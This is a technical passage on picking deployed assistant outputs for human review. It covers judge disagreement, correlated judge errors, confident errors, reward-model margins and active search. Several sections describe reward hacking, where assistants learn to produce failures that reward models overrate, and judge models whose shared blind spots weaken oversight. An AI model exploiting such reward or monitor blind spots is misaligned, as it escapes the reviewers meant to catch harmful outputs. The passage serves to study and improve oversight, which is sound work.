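This measure separates disagreement from shared doubt. Two judges who both put the chance of harm at 50% are as uncertain as possible, but their disagreement is zero. If one gives 1% and the other 99%, the average is again 50%, but the disagreement is 0.92 bits. Here one judge has probably detected something the other missed, or applied a different rule.

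### A different aim from finding failures

Both methods aim to select outputs whose labels would teach a classifier the most, usually those near its decision boundary. The output most likely to be a failure may be far from that boundary. Entropy is the same at failure probabilities of 1% and 99%, so uncertainty sampling gives a conversation that is almost certainly a serious failure the same priority as one that is almost certainly harmless, and ranks both below one with a 50% probability of failure. A reviewer who wants to find failures would start with the conversation at 99%. Lewis and Gale considered it reasonable to start with the texts most likely to be relevant when finding those texts matters more than the final classifier.

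The two rules can select the same outputs when failures are very rare. If a well-calibrated screening score never exceeds 50%, the outputs closest to 50% also have the highest scores.

Reviewing outputs near the boundary can also improve the detector, so that later reviews find more failures. The queue from the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate gave 1.8 failures in 2,000 reviews. If 500 labels on borderline cases cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% without lowering recall, the remaining 1,500 reviews would find about 13. Whether 500 labels can do that depends on the detector, and a team with an urgent failure to find may not want to wait.

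### Signals from language models

The simplest committee of language models is a panel of judges that apply the same rubric to the same output. In Seung's theory, committee members are drawn at random from all the classifiers that fit the labels, so they represent the full range of possible answers. But language models have learned from much of the same text, and their agreement may only reflect that shared training.

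A team can also ask the assistant the same question several times and compare the answers. This works well for occasional errors but can miss frequent ones. If the assistant gives a wrong dose half of the time, eight new attempts will all repeat the error only 0.4% of the time. If it gives the wrong dose 95% of the time, all eight will repeat it 66% of the time, and the answer will look reliable. Making eight attempts at each of the 10 million conversations would also mean generating 80 million more, and a team can't safely rerun an agent's task if it involves sending real payments.

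Other signals cost less:

- Stated confidence is a percentage that the model gives when asked how sure it is.
- Token log-probabilities, a by-product of generating text, show how likely the model considered each piece of its answer.
- P(True) comes from showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and reading off the probability it assigns to "true".
- A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use one.

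A judge's uncertainty is about whether an output is harmful, while an assistant's is about what to say. Comparing an assistant's repeated answers is therefore better for finding factual errors than for finding misuse, since an assistant that writes a convincing phishing email on all eight attempts shows no uncertainty.

### An example with three judges

Suppose three judges each miss 20% of serious failures. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.8% of failures ($0.2^3$), all three flag 51.2% ($0.8^3$), and they split on the other 48%. If their errors are identical, they never split, and all three miss the same 20%.

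With independent errors, a team that read everything with at least one flag would miss fewer than one failure in a hundred. But it would also have to read the false alarms. Suppose each judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, again independently. The running example then looks like this:

| Judges who flag the conversation | Serious failures | Harmless conversations | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
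| 3 | 51 | 10 | 84% |
| 2 | 38 | 2,970 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 294,000 | 0.003% |
| 0 | 1 | 9.7 million | almost zero |

When three models vote, vote entropy gives conversations flagged by one model the same score as those flagged by two. A team that read 2,000 of these split-vote conversations at random would find about 0.3 failures and miss the 51 that all three models flagged. If the team instead started with the conversations that had three flags and moved on to those with fewer, it would find about 76 failures in 2,000 reviews.

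If the judges make identical errors, using several has no advantage over using one. They would all flag the same 80 failures and the same 100,000 harmless conversations, so 2,000 reviews would find 1.6 failures on average.

When judges share some of their false alarms, conversations on which they disagree can yield more failures per review than those they all flag. Suppose all three judges wrongly flag the same 10,000 harmless conversations, such as crime fiction, and the rest of their errors are independent. The yield of unanimous flags drops from 84% to 0.5%, while conversations with two flags yield 1.6%. Reading 2,000 conversations with two flags would find about 31 failures, compared with 10 from 2,000 unanimous ones. Reviewing twenty unanimous flags would be enough to tell whether their yield is near 84% or 0.5%.

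### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

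Shared errors also affect how a judge model marks another model's work. If an assistant and its judge both treat an unsafe 50 mg dose as safe, the judge won't flag the answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for those models' accuracy.

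Researchers apply the same design-effect formula to panels of judges as to clustered conversations. They treat the panel as one cluster and use the average correlation between the judges' errors to calculate the panel's number of effective votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two responses was better. Its judges included GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were among the strongest models of 2026.

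| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three on safety questions | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, strong and small models mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

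To apply these numbers to the three judges above, suppose that they all give the same verdict on 56% of failures and err independently on the rest, which gives an error correlation of 0.56. They would then disagree on about 21% of failures instead of 48%, and all three would miss nearly 12% instead of 0.8%.

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. On the 681 questions where the judges split, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Reviewing all the split questions would therefore have found about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, a recall of 90%, but reviewers would have had to read 68% of the questions. The 37% error rate among those questions is also not far above the 28% they would find by reading questions at random.

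Changing the judges' instructions is unlikely to help much. Rewording them hardly changed the correlation in Kohli's tests, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Using different model families has had mixed results. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. But Kohli's most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

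Adding weaker judges increases independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between strong judges and small open ones. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so many of the extra disagreements would come from their mistakes. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

The correlation among the strongest judges may partly reflect errors in the answer key. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that gets the answer right appears to have made the same mistake. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge also erred independently on 4% of pairs, the judges would appear to be about 92% accurate, close to their measured accuracy, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of random label errors only on the small models,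 which make so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels hardly matter.

A low average correlation isn't always reassuring either. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels so that a group of judges with a similar bias failed together. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but its majority verdicts became less reliable. A team could check for this by looking at which judges vote together on known failures.

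### Confident errors in financial answers

Any method that sends reviewers to uncertain outputs steers them away from confident errors. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how common these errors are for three models that answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a benchmark on company filings. An answer counted as confident if eight new attempts at the question all matched it. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

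Wang then ranked all the answers by four signals and counted how many errors a reviewer would catch with a fixed budget. Two rankings used the model's output, one with P(True) alone and one with P(True) combined with token log-probabilities. The other two used probes, one that read the model's internal states just before it began to answer and one that read them during the answer. The table shows the share of errors caught when reviewers read 20% of the answers.

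| Model | Errors counted | P(True) | Combined output signals | Probe before the answer | Probe during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | all | 37% | 38% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | confident | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | all | 36% | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | confident | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | all | 32% | 38% | 39% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | confident | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% |

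Reading at random would catch 20% of the confident errors in every row. The output-based rankings caught 7% to 25%, at best slightly more than chance. They did much worse for Llama because they used up the budget on answers that showed visible uncertainty. The probes did better, catching 26% to 40%, but still left most confident errors unread.

With a review budget of 10%, the probe that read the answer caught 22% to 27% of all errors, and P(True) caught 18% to 22%. With a budget of 30%, the probe caught 51% to 58% and P(True) caught 44% to 50%. The probe had its clearest advantage on calculation and sign errors. In a typical calculation error, the model picks the right figures from the filing but applies the wrong operation to them. The output signals were little better than chance at detecting these errors.

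These results may not carry over to serious failures. The models were small, the answers were all numbers, and 30% to 40% of them were wrong. A budget of 20% of outputs is also a thousand times the 0.02% in the running example. Wang didn't test a separate judge that checks the answer's working, which many teams would try first.

Probes also need examples to learn from. FinQA supplied about 1,800 wrong answers from Qwen alone, whereas the assistant has only 100 serious failures, nearly all of them undiscovered. A team could train a probe on failures from tests, but Wang's probes transferred poorly even between two sets of financial questions. Their AUC was 0.07 to 0.16 lower on the other set, and they usually did worse there than the output signals.

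### Searching for confident errors by group

Researchers who study classifiers call confident errors "unknown unknowns". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained only on black dogs and on cats of other colours. It learns to tell them apart by colour, so it labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Reviewing the cases where its confidence is low won't reveal the problem, because white dogs won't be among them.

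The method uses only confident predictions and groups them by similar features and confidence. It then treats the choice of group as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each group is like a slot machine with an unknown payout. A person first checks one case from every group. After that, the method repeatedly picks the group with the highest sum of its average success so far and a bonus that is larger for groups with fewer checks. The person checks a random case from that group, and the method updates the averages as cases run out.

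On pictures of cats and dogs, with review limited to 20% of the confident predictions, the method did better than choosing images at random, choosing those least like the training data, or choosing those with the least confident predictions. It soon chose all the images in a small group of white chihuahuas, kept choosing brown dogs, and chose few white cats, which the classifier usually labeled correctly.

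The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features can tell the clusters apart, as Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge. If either assumption fails, the method can do no better than a blind search. Rare failures make the search harder. If a team divides the assistant's conversations into 100 groups, 2,000 reviews allow only 20 per group. Even if 1% of a group's conversations were serious failures, a thousand times the overall rate, a random sample of 20 would contain none 82% of the time.

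Their threshold for "confident" was also low, at 65%. A well-calibrated classifier is wrong on 35% of the predictions it makes with that confidence, so finding such errors is no surprise. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) corrects for this by dividing the number of errors found by the number expected from the classifier's confidence. If a search checks 100 predictions made with 95% confidence and finds 15 errors instead of the expected 5, the ratio is 3, so the classifier is far too confident in that area.

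### Disagreement about the policy

Judges can also disagree because the rules are unclear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve its IT costs. The researchers collected answers from twelve models, scored each one from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and used the standard deviation of the scores to measure disagreement.

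Three judges then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five models broke the spec on 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1% of requests where they had disagreed strongly with one another. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other or could be interpreted in several ways, which may explain how five different answers could all break the spec.

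The judges had the full text of the rules, but any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they interpreted a principle differently. Such cases could easily fill a review queue built on disagreement. If 1% of the assistant's conversations involve a rule that the judges interpret differently, that rule alone produces 100,000 disagreements. The judges' explanations can help distinguish these cases from misreadings. If two judges describe the same facts but cite different rules, the problem is probably in the policy, whereas if they describe the facts differently, one of them has misread the output. A single ruling from the policy's writers may settle thousands of the policy cases, and reviewers can then spend their time on the misreadings.

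## Reviewing by reward margin

A company that trains its assistant on human preferences already has a reward model, which can score any response by predicting how much people would like it. During training, the assistant learns to write responses that score highly. Reusing the scores to choose outputs for review takes little extra work. But the assistant may have learned to produce the very failures that the reward model overrates.

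### Learning from comparisons

To build a reward model, a company shows people two responses to the same prompt and records which one they prefer. The model learns to give each response a single number $r$, so that preferred responses tend to get higher numbers. Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. The probability that response A beats response B is the logistic function of the gap between their scores:

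$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives 55%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training minimises the loss $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the response people chose. The loss is 0.69 for a tie. For a gap of 4, it is 0.02 if people agree with the model's ranking and 4.02 if they don't, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

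The percentages are accurate only if the model is well calibrated, which *RewardUQ* (2026) defines to mean that people prefer A in, for example, 98% of the pairs where the model gives A a probability of 98%. *WildReward* (2026), a reward model trained on real conversations with chatbots, is more accurate when the gap is larger, but it still picks the right response in only 87% of pairs with a gap above 0.2, which make up about half of all pairs. Its scores come from probabilities, so a gap of 0.2 is much bigger on its scale than in the formula above.

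### A margin for an output with no rival

The user of a deployed assistant usually sees only one answer, so there is no second score to subtract. A team can get one by having the assistant answer the same prompt again and scoring the new answer. If the original answer scores 1 and the new one scores 3, the margin is −2, and the reward model predicts a 12% chance that people would prefer the original.

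Like other checks that rely on repeated answers, this method takes a lot of compute and misses mistakes that the assistant makes every time. Two answers that recommend the unsafe 50 mg dose have a reward gap near zero, just as two correct answers do.

It takes less work to choose a cut-off and measure each score's distance from it, but the preference formula uses only the differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Suppose two answers to a question about medicine score 1 and −1, so a cut-off of 0 separates them. A reward model that gave them 6 and 4 would fit the training data equally well, but both answers would pass.

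Eisenstein and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", don't have the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that any other reward model needs an extra calibration step before a team uses its single scores as a safety check.

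### Close calls and low scores

The simplest margin rule sends reviewers the pairs of outputs with the closest reward scores. The argument for it comes from training and resembles the argument for uncertainty sampling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs, so human labels on them are informative.

The rule also makes sense when an extra opinion could change a decision. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes it for scientific conferences. A conference with 10,000 submissions and enough reviewers for 1,000 extra reviews would give them to the 10% of papers nearest the acceptance line. Another review of an obviously excellent paper would probably not change the decision.

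There is no reason to expect serious failures to have small reward margins. Suppose a reward model compares two acceptable drafts of a thank-you note and finds a margin of 0.2. That is a 55% preference, so a small-margin rule sends the pair to a reviewer. The model also compares two answers about a drug, one that confidently recommends a dangerous 50 mg dose and one that recommends the correct 5 mg but hedges. If the people who provided the training preferences tended to like confident answers, the 50 mg answer could win by 4. That is a 98% preference, so the rule would not send the pair for review.

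Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because it describes an average over many pairs. A model can be right on 98% of pairs with a gap of 4 and still be wrong on nearly all of those that involve a confidently stated wrong dose. An assistant trained on the model's scores will also tend to produce more of whatever the model overrates.

Reward models have blind spots of this kind. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one. For the legal and compliance questions, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model added one flaw to each while keeping its length and structure. Eight open reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs, but some did far worse on particular flaws. When the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time, though it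 got every pair right for one type of faulty reasoning. The benchmark records which answer scored higher but not by how much, so some of these mistakes may have had margins small enough for a small-margin rule to catch.

Reviewers can instead read the outputs with the lowest scores. This finds responses people dislike, such as rambling, rude and off-topic replies, along with any serious failures that the reward model scores low. How many serious failures score low depends on what the original raters were asked to judge. If they judged only helpfulness, clear instructions for a crime could score well, and a proper refusal could end up in the review queue.

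### High scores that conflict with another signal

A failure that exploits the reward model has a high score, so reviewers need another signal to find it, such as a user complaint, a model judge's verdict or a measure of how unusual the output is.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used unusualness. They had a small language model answer each of a set of school maths problems up to 512 times and kept the answer with the highest reward. With more answers to choose from, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%, because a larger pool contained more wrong answers that the reward model overrated. They then trained another network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it has seen, so its error $\alpha$ measures how unusual an answer is. Choosing answers by

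$$r - \lambda\alpha,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, gave an accuracy of 81.1% with 512 answers.

Yu and colleagues used the two numbers to avoid high-scoring, unusual answers, but a review team could use them to find such answers. On varied reasoning tasks, very different from the maths problems the second network was trained on, choosing answers by reward alone gave 1.7% accuracy. Combining the two numbers gave 11.0%, and ignoring the reward gave 22.1%. A high reward on an unfamiliar kind of task is therefore weak evidence that an output is safe to skip. Unusualness still won't identify failures that look ordinary, like the 50 mg answer.

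*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) looks for flaws that high-scoring responses share. A language model receives groups of responses, with each response labelled as higher- or lower-scored within its group, and lists flaws that appear only in the higher-scored ones. The prompt allows an empty list, which is sensible because a higher-scored response is often just better. A review team could then search all of its outputs for each listed flaw.

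To see how much a second signal can add, suppose 50 of the assistant's 100 serious failures are among the lowest-scoring 1% of conversations, 20 exploit the reward model and are among the highest-scoring 1%, and 30 are spread evenly over the rest. Suppose also that a model judge flags 80% of failures and 1% of harmless conversations at every score level.

| What reviewers read | Conversations in the group | Failures in the group | Failures found with up to 2,000 reviews |
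|---|---|---|---|
| The 1% nearest a cut-off in the middle | 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| The lowest-scoring 1% | 100,000 | 50 | 1 |
| The highest-scoring 1% | 100,000 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Everything the judge flags | about 100,000 | 80 | 1.6 |
| The lowest-scoring 1%, if flagged | about 1,040 | 40 | 40 |
| The highest-scoring 1%, if flagged | about 1,020 | 16 | 16 |

Here, reviewers find fewer failures by reading the close calls than by reading at random, which finds 0.02. The two flagged groups together are slightly larger than the budget, and a team that read nearly all of both would find about 55 failures.

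These results depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that failures are concentrated at the two ends of the score range. If the highest-scoring 1% contained only one failure, its proportional share, reviewers reading its flagged conversations would find 0.8 failures on average instead of 16. The second is that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's. If the judge also overrated confident answers and caught only 20% of the high-scoring failures, reviewers would find four in that group.

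### Ensembles of reward models

The second signal can also come from more reward models. Suppose three of them compare the 50 mg answer with the 5 mg answer and give gaps of 4, 4 and −2 in favour of 50 mg. The average is 2, which still looks like a clear win. One cautious way to combine the gaps is to subtract their standard deviation, about 2.8, from the average. The result is about −0.8, which gives the team a reason to send the answer to a reviewer. If all three gaps are 4, the standard deviation is zero and the team skips the answer as before.

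An ensemble of reward models helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by training five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turning each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but two built from different language models disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of 16 responses. Ensembles of five reward models also worked better when each member came from a different language model. On a summarisation task, the summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat ordinary ones 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built from one language model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

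Even the varied ensembles shared some flaws. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on an ensemble's scores, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, though only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. All the members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so comparing their scores would not have revealed the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the decision boundary, but that far from the training data all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An output that exploits the reward models and gets high scores from all of them is likely to be far from the training data.

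*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found something similar with a group of language models as evaluators. The group gave a smoother reward during training than a single evaluator did. But later in training, as with a single evaluator, the reward kept rising while the trained model's accuracy on maths problems fell.

Disagreement also seems informative only for some outputs. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the quality of a response, as scored by a larger model. For ordinary responses it was only −0.05. They then trained a model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and the other did not. For those, the correlation was −0.70, so more disagreement usually meant lower quality. A team with several reward models should probably look for disagreement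 among unusual, high-scoring outputs instead of ranking all outputs by disagreement.

### Margins compared with random review

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) compared a margin rule with random review, though the margin came from human scores, not a reward model. In its data, people compared two AI responses on four criteria and also named an overall winner. Each criterion counts as +1 if it favours one response, −1 if it favours the other and 0 for a tie. A simple program averages the four numbers and picks a winner if the average is at least 0.25 in either direction.

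The program made 26,710 such judgments on the later of two data releases. In 487 of them, or 1.8%, it chose the response the person had ranked second overall. Pan and colleagues asked how many of these errors would be in a review queue of 2,222 judgments, or 8.32% of the total. They chose that size because it is the number of narrow conflicts, in which two criteria favour one response, one favours the other and the fourth is tied.

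The table shows the share of errors in the queue at this budget and two others. In the last column, the 1,548 cases in which the person called the responses equal also count as errors.

| Review rule | 1% budget | 8.32% budget | 20% budget | 8.32% budget, ties as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| Smallest margin | 3% | 27% | 64% | 23% |
| Any conflict between criteria | 5% | 45% | 64% | 20% |
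| Narrow conflicts | 6% | 54% | 60% | 24% |
| Any conflict, smallest margin first | 6% | 54% | 74% | 24% |
| Risk learned from score patterns | 14% | 53% | 75% | 32% |
| Risk learned by logistic regression | 13% | 54% | 76% | 32% |

The margin rule caught about three times as many errors as random review, but only half as many as the rule based on narrow conflicts. It did worse than the conflict rule because judgments with the same margin can have different error rates. By the paper's counts, about 6,840 judgments had the smallest possible margin, 0.25. In 2,222 of them the criteria conflicted, and the program was wrong 11.8% of the time. In the other 4,600 or so, one criterion favoured a response and the rest were tied, and the program was wrong only 3% of the time.

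When ties count as errors, the margin rule does about as well as the narrow-conflict rule, and the learned rules do better than both. But the learned rules needed 18,674 earlier judgments with known correct answers, and few teams have a record like that for serious failures.

The errors in this study are also milder and more common than serious failures. A person who prefers one response on two criteria but the other overall hasn't been harmed. The error rate is about 1,800 times the prevalence in the running example, and an 8.32% budget is more than 400 times as large as 0.02%.

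### Targeted labels in training

The strongest results for choosing outputs by reward come from training, where researchers try to get a good model from fewer human labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the better response in every pair in a dataset, and trained a reward model on those labels. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with the label. The lowest-ranked pairs were those where the reward model favoured the response GPT-4o had rejected, and the labels on those pairs were often wrong.

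People relabelled pairs from this low end, and the researchers then retrained the reward model and repeated the process. The researchers left out the middle of the ranking, where they expected labels to be right slightly more than half the time, because they considered human review there inefficient. For the most extreme conflicts, they reversed GPT-4o's label without human review. A team looking for serious failures would instead want people to read those cases first.

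On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the data. On a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7%. On the conversations, each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair.

Much of this gain came from how the method used the labels. The full method repeats human labels in the training data and leaves out doubtful pairs. Without these two steps, five rounds of labelling raised accuracy on the conversations from 75.0% to only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method in the same experiment.

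Unlike researchers who favour near-ties, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that it was better to label pairs with a large predicted gap between the answers. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and compared rules for choosing which two to label. Rules that picked large-gap pairs raised the trained model's average score on four benchmarks by 12 to 13 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points for random pairs. Two rules that often paired one strong answer with another raised it by only about 2 points. The large-gap rules matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labels, though a language model, rather than people, supplied those labels.

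Savings like these don't show that a rule finds rare harms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, describes the aim of targeted labelling as training a more accurate reward model on a limited budget. If one test pair in 100,000 contains a serious failure, a reward model that gets every such pair wrong loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. Preference labels are also relative, so when both answers recommend a dangerous dose, a person may still pick the better-written one, and the dataset records it as the preferred answer.

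A label that makes the reward model more certain may not even help training much. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a navigation task in which the reward model is least certain about a place far from any good route. Labelling that place may do little for the system that learns from the reward model.

The budgets also differ. Reviewing 6% of the assistant's conversations would mean 600,000 reviews, 300 times what its reviewers can read. No published study appears to have tested any of these margin rules on rare serious failures in deployed outputs. A test would need a large log in which people had already found the failures by other means, so that researchers could count how many each rule selected.

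## Letting each review guide the next

Most of the rules described so far settle the reading order before anyone starts to read. If the tenth conversation turns out to contain a dangerous dose, a fixed order makes no use of that, although similar conversations are now the best place to look. Adaptive search does use it. A program and a team of reviewers work in a loop:

1. The program gives every output a starting score, using a detector, a keyword search or a known example.
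2. Reviewers read a batch of outputs, usually those with the highest scores.
3. The program learns from their verdicts and rescores everything they haven't read.
4. Reviewers read the next batch according to the new scores, and the program updates the scores again.
5. The team stops when the budget runs out, or when new batches contain too few failures to justify more reading.

Uncertainty sampling and Active Anomaly Discovery both use a loop like this but pick different outputs. The right choice depends on what the team wants from each review.

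### Active learning and active search

Active learning aims for a better classifier. In active search, the team wants to find as many failures as possible before the budget runs out, and a better classifier is useful only if it leads to more of them. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, worked out the best possible strategy for active search. They measure the value of a set of reviews $D$ by the number of targets in it,

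$$u(D)=\sum_{i\in D} y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if item $i$ is a target and 0 otherwise. They contrast this with active surveying, which aims to estimate the total number of targets and therefore favours reviews that reduce the variance of the estimate. The two correspond to discovery and estimation.

With one review left, the best choice in active search is the output most likely to be a failure. With more reviews left, a less likely output can be the better choice. Suppose two conversations use the same jailbreak, with a 10% chance that both are failures and a 90% chance that neither is. A third, unrelated conversation has a 15% chance of being a failure. Reviewers have time for two of the three. If they start with the unrelated conversation, they find 0.25 failures on average (0.15 + 0.10). If they start with one of the pair, they learn whether the other is a failure too. They then review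 the other one if it is a failure and the unrelated conversation if it isn't. This way they find 0.335 failures on average (2 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15).

Garnett and colleagues prove that in specially constructed cases, a program that plans further ahead can beat one that plans less far ahead by any factor. The gain was modest in their test on 38,079 real research papers, where the targets were the 2,198 from one machine-learning conference. The program started with one known target and judged similarity by citations. In 500 reviews, it found 167 targets on average when it considered only the next choice, 180 when it planned two choices ahead, and 187 when it planned three. Random selection would have found about 29. Planning three choices ahead by brute force would have taken about 146 days for each review, but the researchers cut this to 15 seconds by ruling out papers that could not be the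 best choice.

The program's score was simple. If reviewers have already read $m$ of an item's 50 nearest neighbours and $k$ of those were targets, the estimated chance that the item is a target is

$$\frac{\gamma+k}{1+m},$$

where $\gamma$ is the estimate for an item with no reviewed neighbours. A team that used this formula for the assistant might set $\gamma$ to 1 in 100,000. One confirmed failure would then raise the estimate for an unread conversation next to it from 0.001% to about 50%. That is probably far too high, but it sends the reviewers to the right place.

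### Starting without a known failure

Like Active Anomaly Discovery, any such loop is hard to start without a known failure. In the running example, reviewers picking conversations at random would read about 100,000, on average, before finding the first failure. At three minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours.

In "Why Label When You Can Search?" (2010), Josh Attenberg and Foster Provost proposed that people look for examples themselves instead of labelling whatever a program shows them. They considered advertisers who want to keep their ads away from objectionable web pages, which are common enough to worry an advertiser but too rare for ordinary sampling to supply many examples. When one class was extremely rare, even basic directed search worked far better than active learning. Finding an example by search usually costs more than labelling one, so they also tested a mixture of the two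 methods for cases where neither had a clear advantage.

For the assistant, staff could search the log for drug names, read user complaints, or look at conversations in which the user's mood worsened, as Sheahan did at OpenAI. They could also provoke the failure in a test and use that conversation as the first example. If reviewing a conversation takes three minutes, fifty hours of this work would use half the time available for review, but it would be worthwhile if it produced one real failure. Except for reading complaints and looking for worsening mood, these methods require someone to have thought of the failure first.

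### Finding documents for lawsuits

In a lawsuit, one side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents and hand over the relevant ones. In 2014, Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, compared three ways of doing this with the help of a classifier:

- With *top-ranked selection*, which they call continuous active learning, reviewers read the 1,000 documents with the highest scores, the program retrains, and this continues for as long as the review lasts.
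- With *uncertainty-based selection*, reviewers read the 1,000 documents the classifier is least sure about, and the program retrains. At some point the team ends the training, and reviewers work down the classifier's final ranking.
- With *random selection*, reviewers label randomly chosen documents to train the classifier, then work down its final ranking.

In the main experiments, top-ranked and uncertainty-based selection both started with 1,000 documents drawn at random from keyword search results. Both used the same type of classifier throughout.

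Four of the eight tasks used the same 723,537 documents with different topics, from financial forecasts to fantasy football. The other four came from real legal proceedings and had between 293,549 and 1,118,116 documents each. The experiments used decisions from earlier reviews, including the mistaken ones, to simulate the reviewers.

The table shows how many thousand documents reviewers had to read, including those used for training, to reach 75% recall. "Best" means the researchers ended training at the ideal point, which a real team could identify only in hindsight. "2,000" means they ended training after 2,000 documents.

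| Task | Relevant documents | Top-ranked | Uncertainty, best | Uncertainty, 2,000 | Random, best | Random, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 2,454 (0.34%) | 6 | 7 | 237 | 56 | 284 |
| 202 | 9,514 (1.31%) | 11 | 12 | 34 | 26 | 47 |
| 203 | 1,826 (0.25%) | 6 | 6 | 43 | 99 | 521 |
| 207 | 8,850 (1.22%) | 11 | 13 | 55 | 35 | 103 |
| A | 4,001 (0.36%) | 11 | 12 | 210 | 85 | 502 |
| B | 6,236 (1.52%) | 8 | 10 | 119 | 20 | 142 |
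| C | 1,170 (0.48%) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| D | 15,926 (3.92%) | 18 | 18 | 60 | 37 | 55 |

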